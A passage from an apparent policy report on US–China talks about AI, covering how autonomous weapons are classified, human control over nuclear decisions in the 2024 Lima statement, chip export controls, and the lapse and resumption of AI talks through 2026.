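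If the enemy jams the radio link and the drones keep hunting until their batteries run out, the jamming alone doesn't change the American classification, which depends on who selects the targets. For China, losing the link matters a great deal because nobody can suspend the swarm any more.

| What the swarm does | American directive (2023) | Chinese paper (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a tank formation that an officer picked, and the officer can call it off | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Acceptable |
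| Hunts for any tank in an area, and the officer can call it off | Autonomous, senior review needed | Acceptable |
| Hunts for any tank in an area, and nobody can call it off | Autonomous, senior review needed | Not acceptable, but not clearly unacceptable either |
| Attacks anything it finds, cannot be stopped and learns abilities nobody expected | Autonomous, and very unlikely to pass review | Unacceptable |

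The third swarm is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under the Chinese scheme. It fails the test for an acceptable weapon, but it attacks only tanks and does not learn on its own, so it lacks two of the five features of an unacceptable one. The three American officials could approve it if tests showed that it would stay within its assigned area and stop on time.

Such weapons already exist. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. China bought Harpys in the 1990s. An operator could not recall the original model after launch, so it would be hard to classify as acceptable under China's own paper.

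Some drones could move from one category to another without any visible change. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can find and track targets by itself and work in a swarm. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether it attacked. The American army could therefore change the drone from semi-autonomous to autonomous by altering its orders or settings, and a Chinese inspector could not tell from the airframe.

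### Nuclear weapons

American policy is much firmer on nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This covers both the launch order and the assessments that inform it, such as an officer's judgment of whether a radar has detected missiles or a flock of birds. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that summer.

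In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum-25, and the framework released with it forbade American agencies to use AI to remove people from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. The published text of Trump's memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although it orders a classified annex that might. The United States has therefore dropped one written prohibition without announcing a different policy. Trump's memorandum cannot repeal the defence act of December 2024, in which Congress stated that AI must not undermine the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

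Since its first nuclear test in October 1964, China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. In July 2024 it proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiate a no-first-use treaty. The United States has declined to make such a promise. A no-first-use policy restricts when a country may fire, but doesn't specify whether a person or a computer decides. A fully automatic system that retaliated after a real nuclear attack would be consistent with it. China made no comparable public commitment on human control of nuclear decisions until the leaders' statement in Lima in November 2024.

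The difference between the two promises matters more if China plans to launch its missiles before enemy warheads land, and the Pentagon believes China is preparing to do so. Chinese officers would then have minutes to decide, and would depend heavily on satellites, radars and the software that interprets their data. If that software mistook a rocket carrying a satellite for an attack, China could break its no-first-use promise while believing it was retaliating.

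### Summits and votes

A growing number of governments and campaign groups want international rules on autonomous weapons, or a ban on them, mainly for ethical reasons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Some American military leaders have argued that the United States may have to build such weapons if its competitors do.

The two governments have sometimes agreed and sometimes differed in international forums. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, both joined about 60 governments in a general call for the responsible use of military AI. At the same summit, the United States presented its own political declaration, with non-binding commitments on matters such as testing, training and legal review. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but China had not. The first draft included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that promise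 from the version that other governments endorsed in November 2023.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 countries backed, including the United States. China attended but did not endorse it, and offered little public explanation. The blueprint called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, as American policy did. Two months later, in Lima, China accepted a narrower sentence about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final text, and the United States and China were not among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but unwilling to restrict themselves while rivals pressed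 ahead.

The United States has changed its votes on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly more than China has. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and China abstained. In December 2025, under Trump, the United States joined Russia in voting against that year's resolution, which passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. China abstained again. Both governments have argued that the Geneva talks are the right place to discuss autonomous weapons. Decisions there require consensus, so either government can block a text, whereas the General Assembly can adopt one over their objections.

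In December 2025 the Assembly also passed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France opposed it, but China did not. Three of those opponents had promised human control in 2022, so voting against the resolution did not mean rejecting human control itself. The US vote does suggest that Washington prefers to make its own commitment rather than accept one written by other governments.

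The Geneva talks came closer to an agreement in early September 2026, when hundreds of diplomats met to negotiate a text that might become binding. On the last day, the American and Russian delegations pressed for changes for about 15 hours, Adevărul reported. They had a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike removed from the text. Requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably were also removed, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that weak rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control. Eleven weeks later, Bessent reported the understanding with China on human involvement in major military actions.

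### What the two armed forces are building

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the American armed forces. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-assisted targeting, and drew on Ukraine's experience in its war with Russia (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He concluded that no single type of drone wins wars, and that an army needs a system for adapting quickly. The command would therefore bring soldiers together with engineers and companies, and place more spending decisions close to front-line units. Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

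A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of 1 October 2027. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a memo of 30 November set interim deadlines, including 7 January 2027 for sending Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander. The memo describes the command's mission as building large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to destroy a drone than it cost to build.

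Trump could create the command himself, but its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. A Senate bill would authorise a similar robotics command, but the House and Senate had not agreed on that provision by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

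These plans do not require the armed forces to take people out of decisions to fire. A drone that flies itself to a target chosen by an officer is semi-autonomous, and many of the new systems may work that way. National Law Review reports that the Army, for instance, wants autonomous resupply boats and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028, as well as autonomous artillery. But with more drones, each operator has less time for each one.

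China has not announced a comparable command, but its armed forces are pursuing the same technology. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as evolving towards "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for using AI throughout the force to fight. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. Earlier that year, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and could carry out support missions on its own.

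In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a swarm of more than 200 drones and reported that a single soldier could supervise it. If each drone proposed one target and the soldier spent ten seconds on each, checking them all would take over half an hour. The soldier could still stop the whole swarm with one command, so the swarm could count as acceptable under China's 2022 paper. To count as semi-autonomous under the American directive, the swarm would have to attack only targets the soldier had selected.

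## The first AI talks and the nuclear statement, 2023 to 2024

On 15 November 2023, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Filoli, a country house in Woodside, California. It was their first meeting in a year, and the military channels that China had cut after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan were still closed. The two presidents agreed to reopen them, to work together against fentanyl trafficking and to start government talks on AI.

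Biden and Xi settled little on AI beyond the intention to talk. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the agreement in a single sentence. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement "a modest deliverable", found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one, and noted that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear.

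The military result was more concrete, although it mostly restored what had existed before August 2022. The two countries agreed to resume high-level contacts, annual defence policy talks, maritime consultations and telephone calls between theatre commanders, the officers who run each country's operations in a region. Their top generals spoke by telephone that December, and lower-level officials met in January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The theatre commanders' call took longer to arrange. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, agreed in August 2024 to set it up, and it took place by video in September.

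Some people had expected much more on AI. Four days before the summit, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. The article, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources, but the presidents made no such pledge.

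Specialists interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) had doubted the word "ban" from the start. Neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit on its use of AI, and a US president arguably could not make such a commitment without Congress. They thought a promise about nuclear weapons was much more likely than one about drones. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, thought "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but found it "a little murkier" for conventional ones. Both armed forces were building more autonomous drones, so a ban on those would have meant giving up real military capability.

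The newspaper's sources may have mistaken a topic of discussion for an agreement. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said before the summit that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control. A year later, the nuclear part of the predicted ban reappeared in Lima in milder words, without the part about drones.

### The chip controls

The presidents met four weeks after Washington tightened its limits on the chips China could buy. The original rules, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. The second threshold mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that must constantly pass results to one another. The rules also covered chipmaking tools for advanced chips, and barred Americans without a licence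 from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

Nvidia's A100, then one of the main chips for training AI models, exceeded both thresholds. The company responded with the A800, which computed as fast but exchanged data more slowly, and sold it to Chinese customers without a licence. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange test and judging chips by their total processing power and their processing power per unit of area. Selling the A800 to China now required a licence. So did selling restricted chips to overseas subsidiaries of firms headquartered in China, which made it harder for those firms to buy the chips through them.

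American officials presented the controls as narrow and called the policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small group of technologies. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the United States was restricting high-end chips and chipmaking equipment so that nobody could use them against the country or its allies, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Karman Lucero wrote in Project Syndicate that the purpose was to limit China's ability to develop its own military AI.

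Beijing considered US export controls on AI chips an attempt to hold back its whole economy. The same chip can help an army sort satellite images or a hospital read scans, so a Chinese company that cannot buy it loses both uses. Biden made no concessions on the controls at Woodside. The American readout announcing the AI talks also stated that Washington would keep preventing advanced US technology from being used against US security.

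Bill Bishop, a journalist who writes a newsletter on China, predicted before the summit that Beijing would want an AI working group "to complain about tech controls", as quoted in Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*. Chinese officials did complain about the controls when the talks began.

### Seven hours in Geneva

The officials met on 14 May 2024 at a hotel in Geneva, with about nine people on each side, and talked for seven hours, according to The Japan Times (2024). American officials had told reporters the Friday before that the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems. They wanted to exchange views on technical risks and were not seeking any particular result, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). On the eve of the meeting, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that the United States was also urging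 China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Their delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

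Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. That fitted an agenda about advanced models, but it left out the people who would have to carry out any promise about weapons. The US Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules, did attend, so the Chinese delegates could complain to it directly about them.

The two governments published separate accounts the next day. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". The Americans wanted AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" so that both rich and poor countries could benefit from it. They also raised "the misuse of AI", including by China, but the statement gave no example.

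The Chinese foreign ministry's account, which Geopolitechs (2024) translated in full, covered the risks of AI and who should govern it. China wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governance. It also took a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), an English report on the Chinese government's website, used the harsher phrase "restrictions and repression".

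| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | US restrictions and pressure on Chinese AI |
| International rules | Build global consensus on safe and trustworthy AI | The UN should lead |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed at Woodside |

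The White House reported in its statement that the Americans had accused China of misusing AI, while the Chinese ministry reported in its account that China had protested about the chip controls. Neither government mentioned the other's complaint. *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, by Keaten and Chan for the Associated Press, reports both complaints.

China wanted a stronger UN role partly to keep American companies and the US government from dominating AI rules, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). This position also appeals to developing countries that have no leading AI companies of their own. American officials, by contrast, put more effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China.

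The meeting produced no joint statement or decisions. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese delegates tried to reverse the tightening of American technology limits and proposed joint research projects on AI. Washington was unlikely to accept either. Joint research would have given China some of the knowledge that the chip controls were meant to keep from it.

### Why no second round followed

In August 2024 Sullivan and Wang agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). They did not announce a date, and the second round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

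Ryan Hass, who had handled China on President Barack Obama's National Security Council, blamed poor preparation. In the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the 2024 meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said that the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they would achieve. He wanted diplomats to agree on both before the next delegations met. The two governments had six months between Woodside and Geneva, so lack of time cannot fully explain the problem.

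Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The lists of ministries support this only in part. Chhabra and Center did specialise in technology and Yang was a diplomat, but at least three of the six Chinese bodies dealt with science, industry or the internet. Singer's description may fit the people who did most of the talking better than the whole delegation.

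Four people who attended the talks said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as largely theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. The Americans had arrived with high hopes, according to these sources, although officials had told the press beforehand to expect no particular result. Sullivan attributed the Chinese attitude to distrust and said that Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

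Beijing's suspicion is understandable. The United States was trying to slow China's AI progress with chip controls, and was now asking China to discuss the dangers of AI. If Chinese officials had agreed that advanced models were extremely dangerous, Washington could have quoted them in defence of the controls.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China would regard any agreement limiting its AI as arms control, and that Beijing distrusts arms control partly because it never had a shock like the Cuban missile crisis, which led Washington and Moscow to agree on their hotline. But China was not asked to limit anything at the Geneva talks, so this history better explains why a treaty was out of reach than why officials could not meet again.

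The US presidential election also made a second round less likely. The Geneva meeting took place less than six months before the vote, and Donald Trump's victory in November left Biden's officials with about ten weeks in office, so Beijing had little reason to explain its thinking on AI to them.

Of these causes, the dispute over chips probably did the most damage, because preparation could not have resolved it. Singer notes that a "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024, so Chinese officials had no prospect of getting what they wanted most from the talks. Better preparation might still have helped. For instance, the two sides could have given the chip complaint its own hour on the agenda and kept the rest of the day for testing models.

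Despite the dispute, each government co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024. The American resolution, adopted in March, was about safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, adopted in July, was about helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. Both were non-binding and concerned civilian uses. Supporting them did not require Chinese officials to accept the American view of runaway AI or American officials to discuss chips.

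### The words agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

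China published two accounts. The main one, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same words about nuclear weapons in its English version as the American text, but it omits the sentence on military AI. Where the American text refers to addressing AI's risks and improving its safety, the Chinese account mentions only international cooperation and "AI for good for all".

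About three and a half hours later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted a longer text by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). It contained everything missing from the first text, including the risks of AI and a "prudent and responsible attitude" towards its military use, and listed all of this among the "common understandings" the two presidents had reached. Comparing the White House text with only the first Chinese one would have given the false impression that Washington was claiming more than Beijing had accepted.

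The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, but its intention is clear enough because it appears in a paragraph about AI in all three texts. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the link explicit by reporting that the presidents wanted human control "instead of AI", a phrase that neither government's readout contains.

Read literally, the Lima sentence would rule out any machine that decides on nuclear use, even one without AI. In the 1980s Soviet engineers considered a system that would retaliate automatically if an American strike killed the leadership, but they ultimately kept a few officers in a bunker to make the final choice. The automatic version could have run on simple electronics and sensors, and the sentence would still have prohibited it.

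The verb "affirm" is weaker than many later descriptions suggest. Affirming a need expresses a belief about what ought to happen without accepting an obligation, as a promise would. Sullivan later told PBS that the two countries had agreed, "as a matter of policy", never to hand the decision to an AI. The negotiators may have meant that, but neither government committed in writing to any particular action or restraint.

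### From the first warning to the launch

The statement covers less of the nuclear system than some accounts imply. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, for example, describes an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The presidents spoke only of the decision to use those weapons, which is one part of command and control.

The 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France was wider than the US–China statement because it covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The table compares the two texts.

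| Stage | What happens | Does the Lima sentence require human control? | Does the 2022 wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars detect heat or movement | No | Yes, where it is critical |
| Warning | Computers and duty officers flag a possible attack | No | Yes, where it is critical |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and who launched it | No | Yes, where it is critical |
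| Advice | Commanders give the leader options | No | Yes, where it is critical |
| Decision | The leader orders the use of nuclear weapons or declines to | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission | Staff send a coded order and crews check that it is genuine | No | Yes, where it is critical |
| Release | Crews launch the weapons | Only in that a person must have decided on it | Yes, where it is critical |

During sensing, software already has to separate a missile's heat from other sources, such as a fire or sunlight on clouds, because no person could watch the raw signals from a whole continent. AI could make this sorting more accurate, but it could also fail in ways its designers never tested for, such as when an enemy feeds it misleading signals.

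Human judgment has mattered most in warning and assessment. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. If an AI system had held his job and passed the alarm on as confirmed, the Soviet leader would still have made the decision, so even a nuclear war ordered in response to the false alarm would have been consistent with the Lima sentence.

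When software advises a leader, the danger is that the leader has no time to question the advice. A missile launched from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and much of that time goes to detecting it, assessing it and reaching the leader. A president might have ten minutes or less to decide. If the software rates an attack as near certain and ranks retaliation first among three options, the president is formally free to reject the advice but has almost no other information to use.

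The decision is the only stage that the Lima sentence plainly covers, and even here the meaning of "control" is open to argument. A president who hears the evidence and gives an order is clearly in control. A president who, during a crisis, switches on a system that will retaliate by itself if it detects nuclear explosions on his territory may not be, because he decides before knowing whether an attack will come. The sentence also doesn't specify which human must decide, so a leader could delegate the choice to a general or a submarine captain.

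Once a person has decided to use nuclear weapons, the sentence permits software to do the rest, including choosing the targets, sending the order and firing the missiles. Unlike the American policy of 2022, the sentence also does not cover decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. This would matter if a leader wanted to call off a second wave of missiles and an automated network was already sending the orders.

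Beijing may have preferred the short version because it left Chinese engineers free to use AI in the early-warning system that the Pentagon believes China is building. It was also easier to accept than a text that Washington, London and Paris had written. When a reporter in Lima asked how China's position had changed since it declined to endorse the broader wording in Seoul two months earlier, Sullivan said that he couldn't speak for Beijing, but that the two countries now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside.

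### What the statement was worth

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the first year of AI diplomacy as modest and the Lima statement as the most significant of them. It was the first time the two countries had jointly addressed AI and nuclear weapons. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* found that the White House's Lima readout largely repeated its Woodside readout, with the notable exception of the nuclear sentence.

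Critics object that neither country gave anything up. The United States had already adopted a stricter policy in 2022, and nobody had produced evidence that China planned to let software order a nuclear strike. The Brookings Institution's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the declaration was not a formal agreement, and that neither side's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other doing the same. In this view, the two governments negotiated over when and where to announce a position each already held.

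Sullivan conceded part of this on the day, telling reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He thought negotiators had to start with a basic principle and build from there, and that this was the most straightforward one available.

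Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, accepted that the nuclear statement may sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit". But he argued that nothing in this field comes easily, because China is sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. By accepting the language from Washington, Beijing would be publicly differing from Moscow. He recalled that the negotiation took more than a year, though he told PBS it took nearly a year.

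Sullivan has an interest in presenting his own agreement as hard-won, but other evidence supports him. In 2023, the United States dropped a similar promise from its political declaration on military AI. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official in charge, explained that many governments had welcomed the promise, but that it might have become "a stumbling block" for countries considering the declaration. The trouble diplomats had getting other governments to accept such a promise shows that it was not a formality, even if few would openly defend the opposite.

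Other governments could also cite the statement. After China endorsed it in Lima, Russia was the only one of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five nuclear powers that had not publicly accepted the principle of human control in some form. Diplomats from countries without nuclear weapons could now raise this with Moscow, and could quote the statement to Beijing if a Chinese general ever proposed automatic retaliation.

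No outsider can check whether either country keeps to the principle. Inspectors can count missile silos and satellites can photograph them, but the role of software in a launch decision depends on code, settings and how officers behave under pressure, which no nuclear power is likely to let a rival examine. The presence of a person at a desk proves little about human control, because that person may have orders to approve whatever the computer recommends. China-US Focus had warned in June 2024 that even parallel statements by both governments would be hard to verify and enforce.

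This weakness matters less here than it would for a promise to scrap missiles, because a leader who secretly let software decide on nuclear war would gain little and give up his most important power. Xi has spent years tightening his personal command of the armed forces and is unlikely to make an exception for nuclear weapons. The promise is therefore fairly safe to rely on, but it also changed little, because leaders already had good reason to keep the decision for themselves. They have more reason to rely on AI at the stages the promise leaves out, where better software could give commanders several more minutes of warning.

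The better argument for the sentence is that it taught the two governments something about negotiating with each other. Agreeing to it required little of either side, so if Beijing had refused, the Americans would have had good reason to give up on anything more ambitious. Instead they learned that China would accept a specific sentence on a nuclear subject while it was still protesting about chips. Xi objected to the "small yard, high fences" policy at the same meeting, and Biden told him that it would continue. The contrast with Geneva suggests that a single sentence, prepared in advance and approved by both leaders, was easier to protect from the chip dispute than an open discussion among 18 officials.

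The Lima meeting did not interrupt the technology contest. On 2 December 2024, sixteen days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese purchases of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and added about 140 companies to its trade blacklist. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons.

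The statement also did not commit either side to another meeting. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not," he said, and added that the new administration would make its own decisions.

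## How the talks lapsed and why they resumed, January 2025 to August 2026

Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Joe Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Also that day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. The second round of AI talks that Biden's officials had agreed on with Beijing never took place.

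The new administration treated AI mainly as a race. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States did not. By April the two countries had raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 per cent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Geneva that May to bring the tariffs down. Diplomats and security officials had run the 2024 AI talks, but Bessent was in charge of AI for the American side when it returned to the agenda in 2026.

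### Two plans in one week

In July 2025 each government published a plan for AI, and neither plan was built around talks with the other. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released on 23 July, opens by claiming that the country is in a race "to achieve global dominance". Ford (2025) pointed out the same day, in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, that the plan treats this dominance as a foundation of national security.

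Under the plan, Washington would export American AI to its allies, enforce the chip controls more strictly and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes an instruction to federal agencies to use the American position in international diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to counter Chinese influence there. The plan also addressed AI's dangers. It called for government testing of advanced models for security risks, preparation for AI incidents and investment in biosecurity, but it assigned this work to American agencies and their partners.

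China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) three days later at a conference in Shanghai. The plan, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI "an international public good" and presents global solidarity as the only way to make it safe. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it treats the United Nations as the "main channel" for AI rules. Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* reported that Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

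By July 2026, 29 countries had signed on to the new organisation, which will be based in Shanghai. Quartz (2026) described it as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led group with 35 members. The UN also held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July. The dialogue was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies and scientists, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

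These forums did little to get Washington and Beijing talking about risk. If the United States joined the Shanghai organisation, it would endorse China's claim to lead on AI rules, contrary to the US plan, which was for officials to resist that claim. Bilateral talks had the advantage that neither government had to accept the other's forum.

### Chips, copied models and closed access

The Trump administration first tightened and then loosened controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the 2023 rules. It relented in July, and in August it agreed to license the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25 per cent share.

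China was slow to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. By mid-May 2026 Washington had cleared sales to ten Chinese firms, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Reuters reporting in CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026). On his flight home from Beijing, Trump told reporters that the H200 had not come up with Xi, then said that it had. He explained that the Chinese "want to try and develop their own", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026).

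The H200 decision probably improved the mood before the summit, but it did less for talks on risk than it would have in 2024, when Chinese officials came to Geneva to complain about chips. China would not buy the H200, so it was unlikely to make safety promises in exchange for it. China's complaint had also partly shifted from chips to the machines that make them. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported on the eve of the Beijing summit that American limits on this equipment were still holding back Chinese factories, and that a shortage of computing power had forced many Chinese AI services to ration use. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would tighten the limits further. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group saw the summit as a crucial chance for Beijing to get Washington to stop the bill.

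A different control did the most damage to relations. In late September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its trade blacklist. On 9 October China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets, weapons and electronics. Trump then threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later the two sides agreed to suspend the ownership rule and the rare-earth controls for a year, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The ownership rule had put the meeting between the two presidents in doubt, and its suspension helped make the later visits possible.

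Meanwhile, American companies and officials were accusing Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer much of a model's ability without access to its code. By May 2026 the White House was alleging theft on an "industrial scale". Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool with Chinese founders, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

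In Washington, the accusations weakened the case for talks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he would be "very wary" of an AI channel because it would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The risk is real for talks about safety testing, since a description of how a model fails can help someone exploit it. Singer suggested limiting the risk by having the two sides compare how they organise "red teams", whose members try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts that extract sensitive data.

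Restrictions on the models themselves had a more mixed effect. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said had found thousands of major vulnerabilities in operating systems and other software. The company gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair the flaws, but it excluded China and refused a request from a Chinese think tank. The consultancy IDC China warned of a "generational gap" between Chinese and Western cyber defences. A Chinese bank could not use Mythos to find flaws in its software, even if an American bank running the same software could.

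Being shut out gave Beijing both a grievance and a reason to talk. Analysts cited in Chen (2026), *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, said China's priorities for the planned AI talks included Mythos and how Washington would control the release of later models. The suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 also cut off users in allied countries. It came a month after the two presidents had agreed to talk, so it cannot explain their decision, but it gave Beijing another reason to ask who would control the next model.

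By July both governments were considering further limits. Washington was weighing restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese authorities were considering curbs on foreign access to their own most powerful models because of concern about the hacking abilities that Mythos had shown.

### What the presidents said about AI in Busan and Beijing

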